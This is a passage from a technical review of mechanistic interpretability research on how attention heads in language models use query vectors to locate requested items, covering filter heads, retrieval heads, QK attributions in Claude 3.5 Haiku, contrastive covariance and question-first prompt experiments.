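Patching shows that the 79 queries are enough to redirect the model, but not that the model needs those heads. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore stopped the heads from bringing anything to the end of the prompt except information from the start token. On questions the model had answered correctly, accuracy fell to 22.5%. Doing the same to 79 random heads left it at 99.6%. (Removing 79 function-vector heads, only seven of which were also filter heads, left it at 88.3%.)

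They repeated the search and the removal for five other tasks. The percentages are again for questions that the intact model got right.

| Task | Heads removed | Accuracy without filter heads | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the one matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| The same, as multiple choice | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Find the first matching item | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
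| Find the last matching item | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matching items | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Check whether any item matches | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The results for counting and for checking presence are weak. Heads found on the selection tasks failed to redirect counting, although heads found on counting partly worked for selection. Counting may use a similar filtering step together with other components that the search didn't find. For checking presence, patching the chosen heads had little effect even on the task used to find them. Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model probably does this task another way. The model was 98.6% accurate on it after the chosen heads were removed, but this could mean either that the model has no such heads or that the search picked the wrong ones.

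### What the patched queries can and can't move

A patched query might hold the source prompt's answer instead of its condition. If the answer was "Plum", a query resembling "Plum" would match "Apple" better than "Watch". To rule this out, Sen Sharma and colleagues used source lists with no valid item. Causality was still 0.80, so the queries must carry something about the condition.

The queries also worked across languages. In Gemma 2 27B, causality was between 0.76 and 0.85 for every pairing of English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai, including same-language pairs. Moving queries between single-line and bulleted lists gave causality of about 0.80 to 0.83.

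Sen Sharma and colleagues chose the 79 heads using everyday objects, and results for other kinds of conditions were mixed. Causality was 0.836 for finding a person by profession, 0.576 for finding a landmark by country, and 0.504 for finding a person by nationality. Telling the model before the list to recall the relevant facts raised the last two figures to 0.670 and 0.625. The heads apparently work best when an item's vector already contains the property in question.

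These heads filter by meaning, but not by every property a question can mention. For words that rhyme with a given word, their causality was only 0.041. The test included only questions the model could answer, so other components must find the rhyme.

Adding the queries for two conditions, such as "is a fruit" and "is a vehicle", made the model choose, in 65% of cases, the one item that met either condition. The queries also worked when moved between some tasks, for example from naming the matching item to choosing its letter in a multiple-choice list. They worked poorly when moved to or from tasks that asked for the first or last match, even though those tasks used many of the same heads. In these tasks, the query may combine the condition with the instruction about position.

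Sen Sharma and colleagues also tested the role of the items' keys. They patched in the fruit query and swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item. The model then chose the unrelated item in 78.3% of cases. This supports the explanation that the head compares a condition in its query with properties in the items' keys.

Smaller models gave similar results on everyday objects, with causality of 0.826 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.856 in Gemma 2 9B. All four models belong to the Llama and Gemma families, and nearly all the evidence comes from short lists followed by a question in a fixed format.

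### When the search happens before the answer position

Searching for heads only at the answer position can miss heads that use the question earlier. In Gandikota and colleagues' experiments, each image was a strip of panels containing a shape and a letter, and a typical question was "What is the letter inside the star?" The image came before the question, so the question's tokens could attend to it.

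Patching the residual stream at the answer position between prompts that differed in both image and question changed almost nothing up to layer 20. In layers 23 to 29, the patch transferred the location of the source's answer. If the star was in the third panel of the source image, the model gave the letter in the third panel of the target image, whatever shape was there. The patch transferred the source's request in at most 6.2% of cases at any layer. In a text model, a standard request-patching test with this outcome would suggest that the answer position held no usable request.

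The model's representation of the request was at the word "star". When Gandikota and colleagues patched the queries of eight heads at that word, the model located the source's shape in the target's image in 81.0% of cases. When they patched the image keys that eight heads read, the model used the source's layout in 83.1% of cases. Another 16 heads carried the location from "star" to the answer position. With these heads' attention to the text blocked, the model still gave its normal answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when random heads from the same layers were blocked instead.

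In this arrangement, the model searches at the question's own tokens and collects the result at the answer position. As with filter heads, a query encodes the request, but the query belongs to a different token. It is unclear why the two cases differ, because the models, the kinds of input and the wording of the questions all changed. Patching queries at "fruit" as well as at the end of the list prompts would show whether text models also begin the search early.

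### Redirecting the search after a swap

An event described in the prompt can also change the right answer to a question. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied prompts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The contents of boxes R and S are then swapped, and the prompt ends with a question about what Box R contains.

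Patching individual tokens suggested that the model keeps the original descriptions of the boxes and uses the swap to redirect its search when it has to answer, rather than updating the contents of both boxes as soon as it reads about the swap. The final answer, "sock", came directly from the word's original place in the text, while information about the boxes passed through several later tokens.

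Oh and Demberg worked backwards from the answer in five stages to find the heads involved in Gemma 2 9B. They first found the heads that affected the output, then patched alternately into the queries and the values of the heads from the previous stage. They then removed heads that contributed little, which left 38 of the model's 672. When they replaced the other heads' outputs with averages, the correct object scored highest among the candidates in 89% of cases, compared with 100% for the full model. Random sets of 38 heads reached 34%, about what guessing among three objects would give.

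One group of heads acted as a pointer, carrying the answer's place in the list rather than the object itself. When Oh and Demberg copied the group's attention pattern from a second prompt, whose answer was at a different place, the score of the object at that place rose by 6.79. In a control, the second prompt had different objects but the same answer place, and the score of its answer rose by only 0.26.

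They next estimated a direction in these heads' queries that represents which box–object pair to retrieve. Shifting the query along this direction changed the most-attended pair to the intended one in 47% of cases. Shifting the keys instead did so in 31%. Shifting both together largely cancelled the effect (12%), as expected if the heads match queries with keys. Shifting along a random direction produced the intended change in 6% of cases.

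The same test gave a different result in Llama 3.1 8B. Shifting the keys worked in 36% of cases, but shifting the queries worked in only 6%, less than the 12% for a random direction. Llama may rely more on the keys, or its queries may represent the pair in a way that a difference of averages doesn't capture. So even when two model families have similar groups of heads, the queries in those heads may work differently.

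### Heads that respond to only one city

Variengien and Winsor examined Pythia-2.8b on the story questions and found that the roles of particular heads were less consistent than filter heads and the rebinding circuit suggest. They used path patching, with altered prompts that asked a different question, to measure how much each head and feed-forward layer contributed directly to the right answer. For each prompt, they listed the components responsible for more than 3% of the total effect.

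On average, only 18% of these components were shared across prompts. Repeated measurements on the same prompt gave an overlap of 83%, so noise in the method doesn't explain this. Even among prompts that asked the same question, the overlap was only 23% for questions about the city and 56% for questions about the time of day. Some heads contributed for only one city. A head in layer 20, for example, retrieved "Valencia" but had little direct effect when the story took place elsewhere.

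The two studies measured different things, so both results can be right. The filter-head search selects heads that work across many items, so it would tend to miss a head that works only for Valencia. Variengien and Winsor included anything that crossed a threshold on a single prompt, and they measured only direct effects on the output. General heads in middle layers could locate the city, and more specialized heads could then help produce its name. Model size may also matter, since Pythia-2.8b is smaller than any model in which Sen Sharma and colleagues found filter heads. Running both searches on one model would help separate these explanations.

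Attention heads are only part of the mechanism. Variengien and Winsor took prompts that asked for the season and forced every head to attend to the story as it would if the question were about the character's name. The model then gave the name a probability of only 0.14, compared with 0.69 after request patching. The feed-forward layers' direct contribution was 26% smaller than on natural prompts. They suggest that late feed-forward layers still had access to the original question and worked against an answer that didn't fit it, but they haven't tested this.

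### Retrieval heads and query-focused retrieval heads

Much of the work on long texts selects heads by their attention. Wu and colleagues identified what they called retrieval heads by hiding a short fact in a long, unrelated text and asking the model about it. They counted a head as copying an answer token if, while the model produced that token, the head attended most to the same token in the hidden fact. A head's retrieval score is the share of the answer's tokens that it copies.

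This finds heads that deliver words to the output, but it can miss heads that determine which passage is relevant. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore measured attention from the question's tokens to the relevant passages:

score of head h = (1 / |q|) · Σ_t Σ_d A_h(t → d),

where |q| is the number of question tokens, t runs over those tokens, d runs over the tokens of the relevant passages, and A_h is the head's attention weight. They used 70 examples from a test of long conversations.

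In Llama 3.1 8B, only eight of the top 32 heads were the same under both definitions. Disabling the 32 query-focused heads made the model fail almost completely at finding a hidden fact. Disabling the 32 original retrieval heads did much less damage, even though the hidden-fact test was used to select them.

A high score doesn't prove that a head uses the question, because the head might attend to a conspicuous passage regardless of the question. When Zhang and colleagues used these heads to rank passages, they corrected for this by subtracting the attention each passage received when "N/A" replaced the question. Comparing two real questions about the same text would be a stricter test for choosing the heads.

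### Different heads for different words of the answer

The set of active retrieval heads also changes as the model writes, which a fixed list doesn't show. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the copying test separately to each generated token. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads passed at a typical token, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads passed at least once. Across five models, the average overlap between the heads active at neighbouring tokens ranged from 0.28 to 0.51, measured as the number of shared heads divided by the number active at one or both tokens.

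Disabling the heads active at each token reduced accuracy on hidden facts far more than disabling the same average number of top-ranked or random heads. This comparison favours the token-by-token set because its heads are chosen for attending to the word the model is about to write, so disabling them naturally affects that word. A small change in attention can also move a head into or out of the set, since membership depends only on which token the head attends to most.

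Using a measure that didn't depend on copying, Lin and colleagues found similar changes on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. They also used either a changing or a fixed set of five heads to select which parts of the text the model could read. The changing set raised the share of exactly correct answers from 39.8% to 45.6% in Llama 3.1 8B. Three other models improved by less than two points, and Llama 3.2 3B fell from 42.8% to 38.4%.

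A head's role can therefore be more or less stable. A head can do the same kind of work whenever it is active, yet be active for only some words, cities or questions. Averaging over many prompts helps find the heads that a task generally uses, but explaining one answer requires measuring the heads on that prompt and at that token.

### Counting directly and after written reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, so they can use the question more than once. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered short records through a long text and asked models to count them. They compared 12 pairs of models or settings, where one of each pair answered directly and the other reasoned first. Reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points. When models answered directly, median accuracy on short texts fell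 from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and 0% with 20.

When Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E4B answered directly, certain heads at the answer position spread their attention over most of the records. Disabling 32 of these heads in Qwen changed the predicted count by an average of 54.5% of the true number, compared with 4.0% for random heads from the same layers. In Gemma, disabling six changed it by 24.7%, compared with 6.0% for random heads.

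These effects are larger than the modest loss Sen Sharma and colleagues found when they removed filter heads during a counting task. The two studies used different models and measures. Sen Sharma and colleagues selected heads whose queries can transfer a condition, whereas Shan and colleagues selected heads that attend to the records. The heads Shan and colleagues selected may collect what the model needs to count without holding the condition that defines what to count.

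When the models reasoned first, they listed the records one by one. Just before each new entry, some heads attended mainly to the next record in the text. Disabling these heads raised the failure rate on the next entry by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, compared with 10 and 7 for random heads. It also made every final count fail, but this is weaker evidence of what the heads do, because disabling random heads raised the failure rate for the final count by 37 points in Qwen and 57 in Gemma.

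Shan and colleagues also tested how the model keeps its place in a list. They copied the internal vectors from one entry into the entry just before it, which should make the model skip a record. For example, if the sixth entry's vectors were copied into the fifth, a model that had listed five records should go on to the seventh instead of the sixth. The model skipped ahead in 24 of 30 trials in Qwen and 21 of 30 in Gemma, and in nearly all of these it then continued from the new place. The copied vectors contained the record itself as well as any count, so the model could have continued from that record without using a number.

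Once the models had written the list, their final count depended on it and hardly at all on the original text. Erasing the models' internal vectors for the original records left accuracy at 97% in Qwen and 70% in Gemma, while erasing the vectors for the written list reduced it to 1% and 15%. An investigator who examined only the position before the final number would find heads that read the list, but would miss the earlier steps where the question determined what went into it.

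## Explaining what a head's query vector contains

The work on filter heads showed that swapping out a head's whole query can make the head attend to a fruit instead of a vehicle. But the swap doesn't show which part of the query represents "is a fruit" or what else the query contains. To find out, researchers can split the query into contributions from earlier parts of the model, or look for directions in it that correspond to a property such as an item's category.

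### How the model builds a query

Suppose a head in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B computes its query at "in", the last token of the Valencia prompt. The calculation has four steps:

1. The layer takes the residual stream at "in", which is the word's starting vector, or token embedding, plus everything that earlier heads and feed-forward layers have added.
2. The layer normalises the sum. It divides by r, the root-mean-square size of the vector's 4,096 numbers, and multiplies each number by a learned weight.
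3. The matrix W_Q turns the 4,096 numbers into a query of 128 numbers.
4. The head rotates the query by angles that depend on the position of "in" in the prompt. It rotates every key by the same rule, so their dot product depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

For a given r, all the other steps are linear. The query is therefore a sum with one term for each component c of the residual stream:

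q = Σ_c R_n W_Q (g ⊙ c) / r,

where g holds the learned weights, ⊙ multiplies number by number, and R_n is the rotation for position n. With this formula, an investigator can calculate how much a head that copied content from "city" contributed to a later head's query. (Some models also add a bias or normalise the query again, which adds a term or a second scale.)

Because the query has only 128 numbers, at least 3,968 of the residual stream's 4,096 independent directions have no effect on it.

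### Splitting the attention score into pairs

Keys are sums too, so the score of position i splits into one term for every pair of a query part and a key part:

s_i = (1/√d) Σ_a Σ_b q_a · k_{i,b}.

If each part is the output of one earlier component, the terms show where the match came from but not what it means. Many researchers therefore divide the residual stream with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A feature might be active on first names, for example, or on words about opposites. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes the score as

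s = Σ_i Σ_j z_i z_j S_ij + bias terms,

where z_i and z_j are the strengths of a query-side and a key-side feature. S_ij depends only on the model's weights, while z_i and z_j depend on the prompt. Two features may match strongly in the weights and still contribute nothing to a prompt in which one of them is inactive.

A query can also be divided more coarsely, into a generic part and a specific part. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) splits each query and key into the average and a deviation from it, so the attention score becomes a sum of four terms. The term that pairs the average query with the key's deviation shows which tokens the head favours regardless of the query. Only the two terms containing the query's deviation can reflect a particular question. One of these pairs it with the average key and, apart from effects of distance, adds the same amount to every position,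 which the softmax cancels. A question therefore has to affect attention mainly through the other term, which pairs the query's deviation with the key's deviation.

### Removing the request in a small example

In an invented example, a head's queries and keys each have three numbers, which stand for "is a city", "is a job" and "is an important detail". "Valencia" has the key (1, 0, 1) and "veterinarian" has the key (0, 1, 2). The query at "in" is the sum of a generic part, (0, 0, 1), and a part that matches cities, (3, 0, 0). The table gives the dot products and the attention weights, which come from dividing the dot products by √3 and applying the softmax over the two words.

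| Query | Dot product with "Valencia" | Dot product with "veterinarian" | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the request for a city: (3, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.76 and 0.24 |
| With the request removed: (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0.36 and 0.64 |
| With a request for a job instead: (0, 3, 1) | 1 | 5 | 0.09 and 0.91 |

Without the request, the head attends more to "veterinarian", because the generic part of the query favours important details. The keys are the same in all three rows.

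In a real model, removing the request from the residual stream also shortens the vector, and normalisation then enlarges what remains. If normalisation restored the query in the second row to its original length, the weight on "veterinarian" would rise from 0.64 to 0.86. Investigators should therefore report whether they held r fixed.

### QK attributions in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, applied this expansion to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. They call the terms QK attributions, after the query and key matrices. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of each layer and proceeded roughly as follows:

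1. Trace which features at earlier tokens led to the features that produced the answer.
2. Find the heads that carried each connection. A head counts for more if it attends strongly to the earlier token and if its value and output matrices turn the earlier feature into the later one.
3. For those heads, list the pairs of query-side and key-side features that contributed most to the attention score.
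4. Strengthen or weaken one of these features in the heads' queries or keys, and observe whether the attention and the answer change.

Their earlier method treated attention patterns as given, so it could show which token an answer came from but not why the model attended to it.

Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The older method showed only that this answer came from the earlier "Sally". The attributions suggested that the heads at the second "Aunt" favored both names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the feature "name of an aunt or uncle" from the keys at "Sally", the model predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

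An earlier step of the same kind put that feature there. At the first "Sally", query features for first names matched key features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.", and the heads copied the title information to the name. The intervention confirms that the later heads use this label in the keys, but it doesn't test what their queries contain.

A variation with "Aunt Mary Sue" shows more about the query. At the second "Mary", the query feature "Mary" matched the key feature "token after 'Mary'", and the query feature "name of an aunt or uncle" matched the same feature in the key. The other two pairings of these features contributed little. The query therefore held at least two pieces of information, which matched separate parts of the key.

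Haiku completes *Le contraire de "petit" est "* (French for *The opposite of "small" is "*) with "grand", meaning "large". Features for "opposite" were active on the query side of the heads that connected "small" to "large". When Kamath and colleagues suppressed these features, the model became much less likely to answer "grand" and began to predict "petit" and near-synonyms such as "faible" ("weak"). Suppressing the key-side features for adjectives had a similar but smaller effect.

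Of the three cases, this one shows most clearly how a request affects a query. The word "opposite" specifies the request, its features appear in the query, and suppressing them there changes the answer as expected.

**Checking a statement.** When asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", Haiku answers "Yes", and with "red" instead of "yellow" it answers "No". Kamath and colleagues found two groups of heads that attend from the colour word to "banana". Concordance heads do this when the colour fits, and discordance heads do it when the colour doesn't fit. In concordance heads, pairing "yellow" with "banana" raised the attention score and pairing "red" with "banana" lowered it. In discordance heads, these effects were reversed. The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the one stated, but they found no clear evidence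 of this.

The researchers then weakened a "yellow" feature in the heads' queries and added a "red" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head could also change the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger interventions than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. This may be because several concordance heads each check a different aspect of the statement.

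The same heads also seemed to check sums. For "18+5=23?", a query feature for numbers that go up in fives matched the "5". Again, there was no clear sign that the model had first added 18 and 5. In both examples, the query belongs to a word in the statement rather than to the answer position.

### Why a list of matching features is incomplete

Sparse autoencoders don't reproduce a vector exactly, and the part they miss appears in the attributions as error terms that have no interpretation. In a multiple-choice example, these terms prevented Kamath and colleagues from learning how the model determined which option was correct.

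An attribution also explains only one position's score, while the attention weight depends on how that score compares with the others. In the invented example, the generic part of the query adds 1 to the dot product for "Valencia" but 2 to the one for "veterinarian", so it lowers the weight on "Valencia" from 0.85 to 0.76 even though its contribution to that score is positive. Kamath and colleagues can compute attributions, including negative ones, for every position, but they have no automatic way to find which competing positions matter.

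Subtracting the scores of other positions helps with this. In *HeadMem*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) did so for two heads in layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B that find words from a question in a long text. For each question, they took the most-attended position just after a repeated question word and examined why it scored higher than 512 random positions. In one head, pairs of features accounted for a median of 86% of the advantage. But the five largest pairs supplied only 8.7% of the total positive contribution, so a short list of top pairs would omit most of the explanation.

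Several heads also often act together. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed fewer than half as many, which suggests that later heads had been compensating. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found a similar spread in the weights, where one pair of query and key components appeared to help several heads attend to recent tokens, not just the head most strongly associated with attending to the previous token.

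Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, reduced this complexity by training GPT-2 further until it used only 0.22% of its attention connections on average, while predicting text almost as well as before. For the prompt *The opposite of "large" is "*, five heads then carried 80% of the influence of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than forty heads in the ordinary model.

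In the simplified model, features for "opposite" acted mainly on the keys, while the queries mostly reflected features for bracketed text. Draye and colleagues regard this as consistent with the Anthropic result, but in Haiku the "opposite" features were on the query side. Both arrangements are possible because "large" comes after "opposite" in the prompt, so the representation at "large" can already include the request when the answer position attends to it. The extra training may also have changed the mechanism. On two other tasks, only about 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same before and after that training.

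### Finding directions in the weights

A learned dictionary isn't the only way to divide a query. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, worked from the head's weights. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a weighted sum of paired directions. Applied to W_Qᵀ W_K, it gives

s_i = (1/√d) Σ_m λ_m (u_m · h_n)(v_m · h_i),

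where each u_m is a direction on the query side, v_m is its partner on the key side, and λ_m is the strength of the pair. A pair raises the score when both tokens' vectors point along their respective directions.

In Llama 3.2 1B, one head had a pair of directions that linked words about festivals with words for months, holidays and seasonal events. When "Halloween" came before "pumpkin", the head attended from "pumpkin" back to "Halloween", and setting that pair's strength to zero reduced this attention. Other directions in the same head seemed to concern locations, so a single name for the head would have been misleading.

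The method finds the directions without examples, but it relies on a language model to describe what they respond to. Cho and colleagues warn that such descriptions can sound plausible even for random directions, and that a singular direction need not correspond to a single concept. Their formula also leaves out the rotation that encodes position.

### Contrastive covariance

An investigator who already has a property in mind can look for it directly. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compare how queries relate to keys that have the property with how they relate to keys that don't:

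1. Collect queries, together with keys that match them in the chosen property and keys that don't. The two sets of keys should be alike in other respects.
2. For each query and key, form the matrix q kᵀ, which holds every product of a number in the query and a number in the key. The ordinary dot product is the sum of its diagonal.
3. Average these matrices separately: C⁺ = E[q kᵀ | match] and C⁻ = E[q kᵀ | no match].
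4. Subtract them: ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻. Anything that relates queries to both sets of keys equally cancels out.
5. Apply singular value decomposition: ΔC = U Σ Vᵀ. The leading columns of U are directions in the queries, and those of V are the corresponding directions in the keys.

The rank of ΔC indicates how many dimensions the head uses for the property. Lee and colleagues estimate this rank by counting how many of the largest singular values it takes for their squares to add up to 99% of the total for all singular values.

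The method was tested on small attention heads trained on artificial data with known hidden properties. It recovered the right number of dimensions when the head had room for all the properties. When the properties together needed more dimensions than the head had, the head represented them in overlapping directions, and the estimates were unreliable. The method also can find only what the investigator chooses to compare.

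### One direction for each category

Lee and colleagues applied the method to filter heads in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. Their prompts listed items from several categories and then asked for one of them. ΔC had rank 1 for fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries, which gives a single direction per category. Queries and keys for the same category lined up within the five-dimensional space that these directions span.

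The rank of 1 could arise because the query hardly varies between prompts that ask for fruit. In that case, ΔC is close to the average query multiplied by the difference between the average fruit key and the average key of other items. Such a product always has rank 1, however many dimensions the head could use to represent fruit. The query direction may also include content that is the same for every category. In the invented example, the method would return the whole query (3, 0, 1), including its generic part, as the direction for "city".

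The keys offer a better test, because subtraction removes what they all share. Lee and colleagues took an item from the requested category and one from another, and swapped the parts of their keys that lie in the five-dimensional space. Much of the head's attention moved to the wrong item, for instance from a fruit to an animal. Swapping the parts in a random five-dimensional space had far less effect. Some attention stayed on the original item, so the head must also have used properties outside these five directions.

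### A query can hold an item's place in an order

A query doesn't have to describe the item it is looking for. It can also specify where the item is, for example in the second of several pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how models retrieve one member of a pair when a question names the other. If the text says "Ann loves pie" among similar statements and the question is "Who loves pie?", the model can find "Ann" in three ways:

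- by position: "pie" is in the first pair, so the answer is the person in the first pair;
- by word identity: the answer is the person linked to the word "pie";
- by a direct pointer to "Ann", which an earlier step has already worked out.

Earlier research on short lists had found strong evidence for retrieval by position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models on ten tasks and found that retrieval by position became unreliable for pairs in the middle as the number of pairs grew, and that the models compensated by using the other two mechanisms. A model of the process that combined all three reached 95% agreement with the language models' next-token probabilities.

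Lee and colleagues located position and word identity in the queries and keys of individual heads. Their prompts put nine objects in lettered boxes and ended with a question such as "Which box is the banana in?" To isolate order, they kept the objects and question the same in every prompt and shuffled the statements, so the word in the question couldn't explain any differences between queries. To isolate word identity, they compared the box of the object in the original question with that of the object in an altered question.

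Across nine heads in Llama 3.1 8B that attended to the right box at least 30% of the time, order usually took up two or three dimensions, and word identity took up nine or ten. Both figures levelled off as the number of objects grew, so they don't simply reflect that number. A head with 128 dimensions can easily hold both kinds of information.

Swapping only the order part of two boxes' keys moved some of the attention to the wrong box, as did swapping only the word-identity part. Swapping both moved most of it, while swapping random parts of the same size had a negligible effect. The heads therefore used the two kinds of information together.

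Lee and colleagues also divided the query itself, q = q_order + q_word + q_rest, and calculated how much each part contributed to the scores. In their example, word identity contributed more than order, but it also had more dimensions. The order part gave some support to one wrong box and the word part to another. The final attention weights would not have shown this. A visible share of the scores came from q_rest, which neither order nor word identity explains. Where the order and word directions overlap, the result depends on which part the investigator removes first, and Lee and colleagues removed order first.

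The order part can't come from the question alone. "Which box is the banana in?" doesn't include the banana's position in the list, so the model must have matched "banana" with the earlier text before forming this query. A direct pointer to the answer would depend on the earlier text even more. This may also explain why filter-head queries moved to another list sometimes selected the item in the same position as the old answer.

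### Does the query depend on the question alone?

HeadMem is a method for answering many questions about one long text without reprocessing the whole text each time. It stores compressed keys from 16 attention heads, has the model read each new question without the text, and uses the resulting queries to select 2,048 tokens of the text for the model to reread. This can work only if queries formed without the text still match the right keys.

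Ma and colleagues measured how much of the correct answer was among the tokens that attention heads selected. In their main control, Llama 3.1 8B read the whole text followed by the question, and 16 heads selected tokens using their queries at the last token. They then recomputed these queries without the text, rotated them to the same position, and matched them with the same keys. The table also includes two other combinations and a random baseline.

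| Query | Keys | 32,000-token text | 128,000-token text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, with the text | From the whole text | 0.913 | 0.812 |
| Last token, without the text | From the whole text | 0.634 | 0.285 |
| Last token, without the text | From separate chunks of the text | 0.619 | 0.478 |
| All question tokens, without the text, in a different selection of 16 heads | From separate chunks of the text | 0.801 | 0.809 |
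| Random selection | None | 0.171 | 0.013 |

Leaving out the text while holding the keys constant lowered the result by 0.28 at 32,000 tokens and by 0.53 at 128,000. The last-token query therefore depends on the text as well as the question. The larger drop for the longer text doesn't necessarily mean a stronger dependence, because an imprecise query has more wrong positions to match in a longer text.

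These averages come from five tasks with 16 questions each, and the tasks aren't equally informative. Every text contained the answers to eight questions, and in one task the tokens HeadMem selected for a question contained the other questions' answers as often as that question's own answer. The two tasks based on real paragraphs, SQuAD and HotpotQA, required selections specific to the question, and both showed the gap. At 32,000 tokens, leaving out the text lowered the result from 1.00 to 0.75 on SQuAD and from 0.88 to 0.56 on HotpotQA. At 128,000 tokens, the result fell from 0.94 to 0.44 on SQuAD and from 0.63 to 0.13 on HotpotQA.

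The queries at the question's own tokens did much better without the text, scoring about 0.8 at both lengths. A single head in layer 2 did about as well as all 16. A query at a word like "banana" early in the model therefore probably reflects mostly the word itself, which is the same with or without the text. Ma and colleagues found that the selected heads in Llama look up words from the question. When a question word also appeared in the text, these heads put 9.0% of that word's attention on the tokens just after its appearances, compared with 0.4% for other heads.

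Such queries fail when the question doesn't mention what the model needs to find. In one task, statements scattered through the text assign a number to a variable, copy that variable to a second one, and so on up to a fifth. The question gives only the number, so it can match the first statement, but the model has to read that statement to learn which variable to look for next. At 128,000 tokens, HeadMem scored 35.8 out of 100 on this task with Llama. When Ma and colleagues put all five statements among the selected tokens, the score rose to 98.8, so the difficulty was in finding the statements.

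The gap at the last token could arise because a model that reads a question with no text before it forms unusual vectors in general. Its queries might then match poorly even if they normally carried nothing about the original text. Computing the query after an unrelated text of the same length would test this. If the result returned to about 0.9, the query would need some text before it, but not necessarily the original text.

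For short lists, Sen Sharma and colleagues in effect ran this test by moving queries between prompts with different lists. The queries usually still worked, so the part that encodes "is a fruit" depends little on which list the model has read. In the box questions, however, "second in the list" is correct only for a particular text. A query can contain both kinds of information, and the proportions probably vary with the question.

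An investigator could measure those proportions by pairing every question in a set with every text and splitting each query into four parts:

q(Q, C) = average + effect of question Q + effect of text C + remainder.

The question's effect on the query vector is the part that stays the same across texts. The remainder holds whatever depends on the combination of question and text, such as the banana's place in a particular list. Removing each part in turn and recomputing the attention weights would show how much the head relies on that part.

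## Checking whether the context was marked before the answer position was reached

A query at the answer position doesn't have to contain the question if the model has already flagged the right item as a match. For example, a prompt might contain the question "Which object from the following list is a fruit?" followed by a bus, a peach, a phone and a pen. The model could flag the peach as soon as it processes that word, and the query would only have to find the flagged item.

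The attention score shows the difference. When the question Q comes after the list, the items' keys can't depend on it, so only the query can:

s_i = q(Q) · k_i / √d.

When the question comes first, the keys can depend on it too:

s_i = q(Q) · k_i(Q) / √d.

If the model relies entirely on flags, the query q is the same for every question, and Q affects the score only through the keys. An investigator who searched that query for "is a fruit" would find nothing, even though the question had determined the answer. Sen Sharma and colleagues compare the two arrangements to lazy evaluation in programming, which computes a result only when it is needed, and eager evaluation, which computes it as soon as possible.

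### Query patching with the question first

In Llama 3.3 70B, swapping the filter heads' queries between prompts redirected the model in 86.3% of cases when the question came after the list. When both prompts put the question first, the same swap almost never worked, even if the prompts shared a template. It would explain this if the model had already flagged the matching item while reading the list. Both queries would then encode "find the flagged item", so swapping them would change nothing.

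However, Sen Sharma and colleagues had selected these heads on question-last prompts, so other heads might have held the condition in question-first prompts. They also patched the whole residual stream at the last two tokens, one layer at a time, from a source prompt into a target prompt with a different list and question. They tracked the scores of several items, including the target's own answer, the item in the target's list that answered the source's question, and the item in the target's list at the same position as the source's answer.

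When the question came last, patching in roughly layers 30 to 55 of 80 made the item that met the source prompt's request score highest in about 70% of cases. When the question came first, patching in these layers also raised that item's score, but never above the score of the target prompt's original answer. The answer position therefore held some of the request in both orders, but in question-first prompts, something outside the patched positions kept the original answer's score higher.

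### Removing the flags and planting a false one

To test whether the items themselves were responsible, Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced each item's vectors in every layer with vectors for the same word from a text that contained no question. The new vectors for "peach" still represented a peach, but held no information about whether it fit the question. Accuracy fell to 46.1% when the question came first and was 96.1% when it came last. The second result shows that the replacement vectors were good enough for an ordinary search, so damage from the replacement doesn't explain the large loss when the question came first. Guessing from a list of six would give about 17%, so the model still found some answers without flags.

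A drop in accuracy doesn't show what information was missing. Planting a flag on the wrong item is a stronger test, because it predicts a particular wrong answer. With the list above, the procedure would be:

1. Write two question-first prompts with the same list. The source prompt asks for the fruit, and the target prompt asks for the vehicle.
2. Run another prompt that asks for the electronic device, and save the vectors at "phone" in every layer. In this run, the phone is the match.
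3. For every other item, save its vectors from a run whose question that item doesn't satisfy.
4. Run the target prompt with all the saved vectors in place. Now only the phone has a flag, although the prompt still asks for a vehicle.
5. In the same run, replace the residual stream at the last two tokens with the source prompt's, in one layer. Repeat for each layer.

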